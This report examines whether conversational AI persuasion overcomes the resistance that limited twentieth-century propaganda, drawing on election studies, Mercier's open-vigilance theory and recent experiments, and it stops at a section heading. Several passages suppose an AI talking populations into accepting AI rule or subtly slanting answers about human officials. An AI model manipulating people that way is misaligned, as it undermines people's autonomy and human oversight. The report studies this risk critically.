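# The historical limits of mass propaganda and whether personalized AI persuasion removes them

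## Propaganda, persuasion and how their effects are measured

Propaganda is organised communication by a state or movement that aims to shape what a population believes or does. Twentieth-century dictatorships could spread it through the radio, press and schools they controlled. Many scholars who have studied its effects, including those of Nazi radio, conclude that it mostly strengthened opinions people already held and converted few opponents. The psychologist Hugo Mercier attributes this to "open vigilance", his name for the mental checks people use to decide which claims to accept. However, experiments since 2024 have found that conversations with AI language models, programs that write replies to a user's messages, change minds more than adverts do. These findings raise the question of whether AI could talk a population into giving up control, even though radio monopolies and state schooling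 converted few people.

Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, ask this partly because a public that had come to accept rule by AI systems might not resist while it still could. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of control in which AI replaces human labour and thought across the economy, culture and the state, and voting and consumer choice lose their force. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while human power gradually declines. A talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, makes a broader case for studying the subject, on the grounds that many routes to disaster, including loss of control, involve an AI system getting a person to do something.

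People who take the danger seriously disagree about its size. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected persuasion technology to improve slowly and defences to improve with it, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together but far from insane. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a danger that doesn't require a propagandist. Companies that train AI on customer feedback may end up with systems that tell people what they want to hear and so lock in the beliefs they already have.

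### Four outcomes

"Propaganda worked" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Conversion is a change from opposing a position to supporting it. During the early Cold War, some people who fled the Soviet satellite states became fervent anticommunists, apparently because of the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster. According to *Communication, Mass*, a five-part encyclopedia article by Janowitz, Schramm and colleagues, many of them had first become dissatisfied with life at home for nonpolitical reasons, such as being about to be drafted into the army or losing a manager's post after missing a production quota. Only then did they look for an alternative, which the broadcasts supplied.

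Reinforcement means strengthening a view people already hold, or making them readier to act on it. A Republican telecast on the eve of a US election drew twice as many Republicans as Democrats, and it changed the voting intention of one of the hundred or so people in the study. The telecast failed only if it was meant to convert people. Addressing supporters can strengthen their commitment, prepare them for the other side's arguments and bring back those who were drifting away.

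This report calls the "act on it" half of that definition mobilisation, because a message's effect on action can differ from its effect on opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and urge them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the signing rate was 19.7 percentage points higher than in a control group that talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who had. The versions of the AI that changed opinion most also did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated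 (0.05). The split between supporters and non-supporters comes from an exploratory analysis. Signing a petition also takes little effort and carries little risk, so the results may not extend to riskier kinds of action.

Acquiescence is going along with a rule or ruler without resisting, whatever one privately believes. Before the draft notice or the demotion, many of the same defectors had lived for years in relative contentment under Stalinist rule, and the regime got what it needed from them whether or not they believed in it. Janowitz and colleagues also report that studies of totalitarian states during and after the Second World War found that mass persuasion became less important to dictators as a basis of control once they had seized power. An AI system, or people using one, might likewise be able to rule a population without ever winning it over.

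### From all-powerful media to "minimal effects"

Between the world wars, many people believed that the media could do almost anything to an audience. Wartime propaganda, the growth of advertising in the 1920s and the agitation of the European totalitarian movements encouraged this belief. Later writers called it the "magic bullet" or "hypodermic" theory, the idea that a message affects everyone in the same way. In October 1938, a radio play about a Martian invasion, *War of the Worlds*, seemed to confirm it. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that at least six million Americans heard the play and that at least a million of them panicked or were badly frightened. But Lowery and De Fleur show in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that his own data fit the theory poorly. Of listeners who tuned in late, 63 per cent took the play for news, compared with 20 per cent of those who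 heard it from the start. Some listeners checked the programme listings in the newspaper, saw that it was a play and calmed down.

*The People's Choice* (1944), by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, did more than any other study to change scholars' minds. It followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. In May, interviewers called at every fourth house in the county, and from some 3,000 people the team drew four matched groups of 600. They interviewed one group seven times between May and November, and each of the other groups only once more. The groups' views hardly diverged, suggesting that repeated questioning had little effect on them.

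After months of speeches, editorials and broadcasts, 53 per cent of the voters did what they had said in May they would do. About 8 per cent switched candidates. The campaign "activated" another 14 per cent or so, meaning that undecided people came to support the party that their income, religion and place of residence already predicted they would. Much of the material never reached its targets. Even in the last twelve days, only 54 per cent of respondents had listened to at least one political talk on the radio, and the people who followed the campaign most closely had largely made up their minds already.

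The sociologist Joseph Klapper turned findings like these into a general account. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957), he wrote that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, although the shares above give a ratio nearer seven to one. His explanation began with selective exposure, people's tendency to seek out messages they agree with and avoid others. People also forget unwelcome messages faster and sometimes misread them as support. Family, friends and workmates bring waverers back to the group's view. Klapper's 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, became the standard statement of the "minimal effects" view. Papacharissi notes in *Uses and Gratifications* that Klapper still found media effects in that book, though mostly indirect, slow and dependent on circumstances.

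This result may not apply directly to dictatorships or to AI. The Erie County study had no comparison group that was unexposed to the campaign. Its extra groups tested the effect of the interviews, so we don't know how many of the 53 per cent would have kept the same preference without any campaign. Both parties were also campaigning at full strength, and their efforts may have cancelled out. Klapper recognised that propaganda without opposition tends to succeed, but argued that such a monopoly can exist only for views that nearly everyone already accepts. That may be true where the press is free, but a dictatorship can create the monopoly by jailing the opposition. Klapper also made an exception for new issues, on which people have no settled opinion to defend. He guessed that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans knew Fidel Castro's name before he took power; a year later most of them had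 an opinion of him, and much the same one. For most people, the question of whether AI systems should govern is closer to a new issue like Castro than to a familiar one like Roosevelt.

In his 1987 lecture *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, Katz, who had collaborated with Lazarsfeld, grouped later scholars' criticisms of the minimal-effects view. Some argued that the media's real power lies in deciding what people think about, which studies of changed votes miss. Others thought the all-powerful media of the 1930s had been a straw man that made audience resistance look like a discovery. The sociologist Todd Gitlin went furthest, arguing that the media exert their power by preventing change, so reinforcement, which earlier researchers had treated as a disappointment, was their main effect. Katz still thought the original findings on short campaigns were broadly valid.

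Newer election studies have produced mixed results. Iyengar and Simon wondered why American candidates would spend an estimated billion dollars on the 1998 elections if campaigns mainly reinforced existing loyalties. PoliSciData's *Partisan Media Shapes Votes Not Just by Reinforcing Existing Preferences* describes a study that followed voters through the 2008 US election and found that partisan media did more than reinforce their existing preferences. *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023) reports that campaigns can change whom people vote for without changing their policy views. *Understanding How Campaigns Matter* cites research finding that the 2020 US campaign swayed hardly anyone but deepened polarisation.

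### How researchers measure an effect

Experiments supply the comparison that Erie County lacked. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which an AI argued for it. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards:

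$$E = \bar{y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Without the control group, the estimate would also include changes in people's answers caused by the week's news, and any caused by answering the same question twice. The average effect across these experiments was 9.4 points.

The paper reports that figure as 9.4 "percentage points", meaning that the average answer was 9.4 points higher on the scale, not that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides. In the petition experiment, percentage points do refer to the share of people, and about 20 more in every hundred signed.

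To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point effect becomes 0.4. Hedges' *g* is a version of this figure with a correction for small samples. Its meaning depends on what is being compared. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI-written messages with human-written ones and found a *g* of 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. The two kinds of message therefore persuaded about equally well in those studies, but this *g* does not measure how much either kind persuaded.

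Effects also fade. The retention share is the part of an immediate effect that remains at a later survey. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. At that rate, a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points.

These figures are all averages, and very different events can produce the same average. Suppose a study measures 1,000 people on a scale where scores below 50 mean opposition and scores above 50 mean support, and compares them with a control group whose scores do not change.

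| Before | After | Average shift | Converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 30 | 100 people at 90, the rest still at 30 | +6 | 100 |
| All at 30 | All at 36 | +6 | 0 |
| All at 47 | All at 53 | +6 | 1,000 |
| All at 70 | All at 76 | +6 | 0 |

The first row might describe the birth of a committed movement. In the second, everyone has softened a little but nobody has changed sides. The shift in the third would swing a referendum, even though no one has changed much, and the fourth shows only reinforcement of existing views. Katz observed that researchers have called the media "powerful" both for influencing very many people slightly and for influencing a few people greatly, and that very few votes can decide a close election.

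To tell such cases apart, a reader needs the spread of answers, the share of people who crossed the midpoint, or at least separate results by starting position. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the statement, compared with 9.4 points among all participants. But someone who moved 15 points from a starting score of 20 would still disagree, at 35.

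## The view that people are hard to persuade in large numbers

Lazarsfeld and Klapper found that campaigns changed few votes. Mercier has tried to explain why, starting from how human communication evolved. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier 2017) argues against a tradition from ancient Greece to Marxism that portrays people as strongly gullible, meaning that they defer to others too readily and so accept messages that harm them. Greek opponents of democracy said that voters would follow the first demagogue to appear. Some later thinkers on the left said that oppressed people fail to revolt because they have absorbed their rulers' ideology. If those later thinkers were right, a future government run by AI might need little more than control of the message. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier 2020) argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

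### Why easily fooled listeners would stop listening

In the 1970s and 1980s, the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague reasoned that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Senders who gained nothing would stop sending, and receivers who were regularly misled would evolve to ignore the signals, much as animals that live in dark caves lose their sight. Mercier set out this argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He gave the example of a gazelle that leaps on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs do well to believe the signal, even though it comes from an enemy. A foetus has no such way of proving how much food it needs. It and its mother both release large amounts of hormones as they compete over resources, and the mother ends up giving about what she would have given anyway.

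Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything they do, and Mercier thinks they could become this open only because they also became good at checking what they are told. To reflect this openness, he uses the term "open vigilance" for what was earlier called "epistemic vigilance", an idea he developed with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and five others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) compares it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also keep loose track of where everyone is going, and they pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

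The evolutionary argument implies only that listening paid off on average in the conditions in which humans evolved. People could still lose heavily to a particular liar or a new kind of speaker. Wiblin made a similar point about food, noting that human appetites evolved for a world without snacks designed by thousands of food scientists. Mercier agreed that the modern environment causes mistakes, but he thinks most of them are rejections of good information. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have nearly always heard the case for vaccination somewhere.

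### How a claim gets accepted

Plausibility checking comes first. A listener compares a new claim with what she already believes and, by default, rejects it if the two clash. To understand the sentence "there is an elephant in your garden", she has to picture one there, and the picture conflicts with what she knows about elephants and gardens. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little extra effort, because understanding any sentence already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and the listener tests the claim only against those.

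People can still accept a claim that conflicts with their beliefs if they trust its source. If you guess that Gil is in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your guess, because he knows his own age and you weren't sure of it. But if a drunk in the street tells you that there is a white elephant round the corner, you ignore him. It is harder to decide when you trust the speaker and are also confident of your own belief, because you have to give up some of that trust or some of that confidence.

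This kind of trust requires the speaker to be competent, meaning she knows the truth, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both can vary with the topic. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a friend might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one of her own. People are also fairly cautious about strangers' opinions. In experiments that Mercier described to 80,000 Hours, participants estimated a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and then saw the estimate of an equally well-informed person. On average, they moved about a third of the way towards it.

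The other way to get a claim past the check is to give a good argument for it. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara thinks that her friend Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. Instead of insisting, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy accepts this, sees what it suggests and may reach Barbara's conclusion himself. If he does, it is because she added a belief to the few he was checking her claim against. Mercier says that arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. In laboratory studies of short logic problems, people who are sure of a wrong answer give it up quite easily when someone shows them the right reasoning.

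Adverts and propaganda broadcasts usually give people neither a reason to trust the source nor an argument. Someone watching a political advert knows who paid for it and suspects a conflict of interest. The advert is too short for a real argument, and if the viewer thinks of an objection, nobody answers it. Viewers are left with only plausibility checking, so the people who accept the message are mostly those who already agreed with it. Open vigilance therefore predicts the pattern Klapper found, even among people who pay attention to the other side.

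The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a rival theory, in which people automatically accept whatever they are told and then make an effort to reject what is false. If so, tired or distracted people should be easier to persuade. His team showed participants statements about supposed words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

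Mercier thinks tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds. That would be sensible, since they are more likely than usual to misjudge an argument, and keeping their current opinion requires no effort. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners, deprived them of sleep and had them read Mao for hours, but hardly any became communists. If Mercier is right, a persuader should prefer a listener who is alert and interested, like someone who has asked an AI about a subject.

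### Intuitive and reflective beliefs

Many people do hold strange beliefs, for example that the earth is flat or that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mercier answers this by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony and guide behaviour directly. If his wife tells him she is at home, he acts as though he had seen her there. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents is frightened, and either keeps quiet or contacts a journalist anonymously. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but they rarely act on them. Those who accuse the CIA of murdering thousands of Americans do so openly, and don't behave as if the CIA might kill them for it.

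Wiblin suggested that Mercier could seem to be defending people's good judgement by leaving out the beliefs on which they judge badly. Mercier partly accepted the point, saying that people are less vigilant when being wrong would do them no harm. A false belief may even benefit them by winning them status among others who share it.

This concession matters a great deal for politics. One citizen's opinion about who should govern has almost no effect on that citizen's life, so there is little reason to check it carefully, but many such opinions together can affect policy. Mercier gives the example of nuclear power. Fearing it does no harm to the individual, but he thinks public opinion plausibly helped to push Germany and Belgium into closing reactors, and he mentions studies finding that thousands of people died because coal plants replaced them. Support for rule by AI could be a similar belief,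 and could decide a referendum even if people never relied on it in their own lives.

### Evidence from election campaigns

Modern election experiments fit Mercier's account well. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments from the United States. In each, researchers randomly chose which voters received a campaign's letters, calls, visits or adverts, then compared their choices with those of voters who received none. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own, which provided ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as earlier studies had, and again found an average effect of zero.

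There were two exceptions. Contact had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when measured immediately, but that effect faded. Campaigns did better in primaries and referendums, where party labels give voters less guidance. A vote on rule by AI might resemble those contests, at least until the parties took sides.

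*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 political television adverts, with about 34,000 participants. Each week throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign, people were randomly assigned to watch current campaign adverts or an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advert moved people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

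An average that small could conceal large effects in opposite directions, for example if an advert won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. Coppock and colleagues checked for this and found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attack and positive adverts, and in contested and safe states. These comparisons can't rule out that a few people changed their minds dramatically, but they make it unlikely that the adverts strongly persuaded one large group while alienating another.

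As in Erie County, the other side was campaigning too, so both studies are weaker evidence about the effects of years of one-sided messages. They also complicate the claim that mass propaganda has limited effects simply because it isn't a conversation, since many of the contacts in Kalla and Broockman's experiments were conversations on the doorstep. A canvasser can answer objections, but may have nothing new to tell a voter about a famous candidate. Doorstep conversations have been more persuasive on other subjects. Mercier mentions an experiment in which canvassers talked with people at home about transgender rights and had a small but detectable effect on their attitudes.

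### Objections to the account

A theory that allows for trust and good arguments can explain almost any outcome. Its defenders can attribute a message's failure to a clash with what people believed, and its success to trust in the source, arguments people found good, an existing inclination to agree, or a belief that was only reflective, which people had no reason to check. The theory is testable only if they specify in advance which of these explanations applies.

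Sometimes Mercier has independent evidence. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen, the ancient physician whose authority might seem to explain why European doctors bled their patients for centuries. So the idea of letting something bad out of the body probably appealed to people without any authority behind it. In other cases he has less evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that he had never found a great explanation for the popularity of homoeopathy in France. Wiblin also asked about multilevel marketing schemes, in which most people who join lose money and could have discovered this with a bit of searching online. Mercier suggested that many of them may enjoy the selling and lose little, but said that he didn't know the data. As Wiblin pointed out, these schemes recruit people through their friends, so people get into trouble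 here by trusting those they know.

Another criticism is that Mercier underrates skilled, self-interested deception. In his view, a shopper who chooses between nearly identical toothpastes because of a small discount or an appealing advert isn't gullible, since the choice hardly matters to her. *Book Review*, an essay about *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict, agrees but adds that responding to such minor cues also leaves people open to manipulation. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. Listeners therefore depend heavily on knowing a speaker's reputation and interests, and a competent deceiver will try to hide both.

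Arguments can mislead too, because listeners can test them only against what they know. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, imagines a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. The AI answers that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity removes some of the ball's energy on each ascent. This is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down and the loss happens when it deforms against the floor. But a student who doesn't know enough physics will find no contradiction and may accept the answer because it sounds expert.

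*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed conspiracy theories with an AI model. It found that the model could raise people's belief in the theories by arguing for them. Mercier could reply that these are reflective beliefs, about which he expects people to be careless. If so, his theory offers little reassurance about them, or about the many political opinions that are also reflective.

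### What open vigilance implies about AI

Mercier told 80,000 Hours, apparently in early 2024, that he had not heard a plausible scenario in which language models would make public debate worse, though he admitted that he knew much more about misinformation than about AI. His main reason for doubting it was that people have little attention to spare, however many articles an AI can write.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called fears about AI and misinformation "overblown". They argued that people who want misinformation can already find plenty, and that most others rarely see any. AI may also make reliable news more appealing, and because reliable news is so much more common, misinformation would gain overall only if AI raised its appeal 20 to 100 times as much. They also pointed out that targeting political adverts at particular kinds of people has had small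 effects at best. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, concluded that AI had not had the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections.

These are good reasons to doubt that cheaper articles, pictures and adverts will transform public opinion, but they apply less strongly to long conversations. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and then misinform them, but they call this "entirely speculative" and leave it out of their analysis. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't test such relationships either, because participants talked with AI models only for minutes. But those participants had far more chance to hear arguments and raise objections than anyone watching an advert.

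Mercier's theory gives a reason to expect such conversations to work. He told 80,000 Hours that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, because he could answer the counterarguments that his books leave out. Mercier said that if AI turns out to be more persuasive than existing media, this kind of personalisation will be the reason, but he doubted that it could reach many people, since they don't have much time. AI does remove another obstacle, which is that Singer can't talk to every reader himself, because a single model can talk with millions of people at once.

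An experiment published in 2022 suggests that answering objections may matter more than conversation itself. Participants who read rebuttals of the most common arguments against genetically modified food became much more favourable towards it, and those who had been most opposed changed most. A simple chatbot that let people choose which rebuttals to read did no better than a plain list. The chatbot's rebuttals were prepared in advance, so the result doesn't show whether an AI that can respond to unexpected objections would do better.

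Trust is harder to predict. Mercier said that it ultimately depends on who vouches for a claim, because someone whose reputation is at stake has a reason to be accurate. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers but argues that it doesn't carry over to AI. A person who sounds confident risks embarrassment if she is wrong, whereas developers train an AI to give answers that people like, and it can sound equally confident whether or not it is right. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, makes a related argument about what he calls "honest non-signals". An AI really is fluent and helpful, but people may trust it as though its fluency reflected knowledge and its helpfulness reflected goodwill, as they usually do in a person, when in an AI they need not.

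Neither Kubsch nor Maynard tests this idea, and the effect might not last. Maynard notes that people learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount AI as well. By contrast, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes a tendency for people who think human sources are biased to turn to AI because it seems more competent or neutral.

People may also come to trust an AI because it has often been right, which is a good reason. But a good record on recipes and tax forms is only evidence of competence, and it doesn't show whose interests the AI will serve on a political question. Joan's friends know when she is selling a print, and many people would probably notice a similar conflict of interest if an AI openly argued that AI systems should govern. They would find it harder to notice if the AI slightly slanted its answers about how well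 human officials were doing their jobs.

Mercier also argues that people often fail to notice when several informants got their information from the same source, and so they count one opinion many times. Widespread use of AI could make this worse. Mercier thinks large changes in opinion, such as the growth of support for gay marriage, depend heavily on years of conversation with family, friends and colleagues. If those people had all formed their views by talking to the same few AI models, their agreement would look like independent confirmation, even to someone who distrusted AI and never used it.

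## The view that conversation with AI overcomes that resistance

Those who expect AI to succeed where mass propaganda failed argue that it can answer each person's objections, as a canvasser does, while talking to millions of people at once. Broadcasters had that reach but couldn't hear objections, and a canvasser can visit only so many people in a day.

King's College London's *Weaponising AI* argues that a brief conversation with an AI can shift voters more than a professional campaign video does, at low cost, in any language and at any hour. It predicts that AI will soon have unprecedented influence over what people believe. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, are more cautious, but they think AI's ability to reply could make it much more influential than conventional campaign media. David Rand, a senior author of two of the largest experiments, told Scientific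 American that the results contradict the belief that people's minds are exceedingly hard to change about politics.

The claim about cost has some support. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with an AI, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. It divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it, and its estimate includes the cost of the first. The paper concluded that AI probably wasn't yet a substantial threat to democracy because it was hard to get large numbers of voters to talk with chatbots. Almost all the experimental evidence concerns the second step, since researchers pay people to receive the message.

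Evidence that AI has an advantage over human persuaders is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which found the two about equally persuasive, covered only seven studies, with 17,422 participants, from a search that ended in May 2025. In four of the seven, the AI wrote a single text instead of conversing, and three of those four used versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Finding that an older model's text persuades about as well as a person's is weak evidence of how newer models perform in conversation.

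### What conversation adds to a message

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversation with an AI persuades people more than text does. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and some participants instead read a 200-word AI-written argument. GPT-4o's text moved readers 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the text moved readers 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. The paper gives these gains as 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.9 is about 48 per cent of 6.1.

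Conversation worked better, but a 200-word text, short enough for a leaflet, was about two thirds as effective. Answering objections may not explain the difference, because an AI can also say far more in nine minutes than fits into 200 words.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers refined a model afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Vargiu and Nai report that when the researchers combined every technique that had helped, the AI moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

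### Voters and candidates

Participants had probably given little thought to many of those 707 issues. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change people's minds about presidential candidates. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

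Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the AI arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of adverts that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Waldron says the AI arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, but Gabriela Czarnek puts that shift at 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

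The effects were larger when the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shortly before their countries' 2025 elections. The AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which Rand called "shockingly large". In a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, the AI shifted support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

The article's referees at *Nature* questioned how much the American result meant. In the *Peer Review File*, one observed that a voter who goes from 100 to 98 hasn't conceded much, and asked how many people had crossed 50 and switched candidates. Vargiu and Nai, also referees, asked whether a single scale running from Harris to Trump might exaggerate the effect by making people judge the candidates against each other.

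These differences resemble the one that Kalla and Broockman found between general elections and referendums. Lin and colleagues' AI had its smallest effects in a contest involving Trump, whom Americans had had nine years to judge, and some of its largest on a ballot measure about psychedelics. The AI seems to have moved people further than adverts do but still met resistance where opinions were settled.

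### Adverts and AI in the same experiment

Comparing a new experiment with old advert studies is risky because the participants and settings differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore tested adverts and AI side by side. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with an AI that argued for it, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advert raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3.

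The AI also argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A technical fault blanked out the human video on this subject, so the researchers used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the video's effect was 5.9 points and the AI's was 13.6.

The AI clearly did better than the immigration advert, but the advert still moved support for a policy nearly twenty times as far as the candidate adverts in Coppock and colleagues' experiments moved voting intentions. Comparing AI's effect on policy opinions with the tiny effects of candidate adverts therefore means comparing two subjects as well as two media. The AI could also make a longer argument. It typically wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, several times more than anyone can say in a minute.

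In a second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had AI models argue with 6,157 people, always against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 in between. Among people who had opposed one of the two policies, the share who supported it afterwards was 26 percentage points higher with Claude than in the control group, and 17 points higher with Grok.

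Arguing supporters out of the same policies was harder, with effects of about 8 to 12 points. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models argued better for the Democratic position, because the policies' opponents were easier to persuade, or because of the two issues chosen.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Outperforming a video doesn't show that AI converses better than a person, because a video can't reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

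In the first three experiments, participants gave their opinion of one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then gave their opinion again. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI or with a human persuader who was online at the time. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20.

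The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They recruited 132 ordinary people from an online panel, 87 others who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters from the world championship circuit. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, had about five practice conversations each and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

Over the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, and the debaters' effect was 6 points smaller than the AI's. Before the second experiment, debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what it would have said at key moments. They were still about 4 points less persuasive than the AI, and matched it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. No individual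 human persuader was more persuasive than the AI.

Debaters learn to impress judges, which may be a different skill from changing the mind of the person they're talking to. For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more.

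The team also found that 48 per cent of people who began as opponents of a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the kind of persuader. In Erie County, about 8 per cent of voters switched candidates over a whole campaign. But some of the opponents in the AI study will have started just below the midpoint of the scale, and some people cross it only because they answer a little differently the second time. Both problems affect the human conversations too, so the gap between AI and humans is better evidence of what AI adds than the 48 per cent alone.

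The human canvassers also did well compared with earlier research. Kalla and Broockman found that canvassing had no average effect on votes in general elections, yet these canvassers shifted opinions by almost 7 points in a quarter of an hour, a little over half as far as the AI did. Much of the AI's effect therefore seems to come from having a willing listener pay sustained attention to a single policy. A government could in principle have achieved this part of the effect decades ago by hiring enough canvassers. AI adds the rest of the effect and can hold the conversation with everyone.

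Some features of the design may have favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, so canvassers and debaters couldn't use prepared answers. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. People may persuade better face to face, where rapport can count for more. Everyone in the study was talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead might not extend to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor.

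AI and humans have been more evenly matched in formal debate. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), an AI model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates, each judged by five independent raters who did not know who the speakers were. The AI won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters. The raters found it clearer and more confident than the humans but about equally convincing. However, they were judging debates they took no part in, so the AI could not ask them why they remained unconvinced.

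### From opinions to signatures and donations

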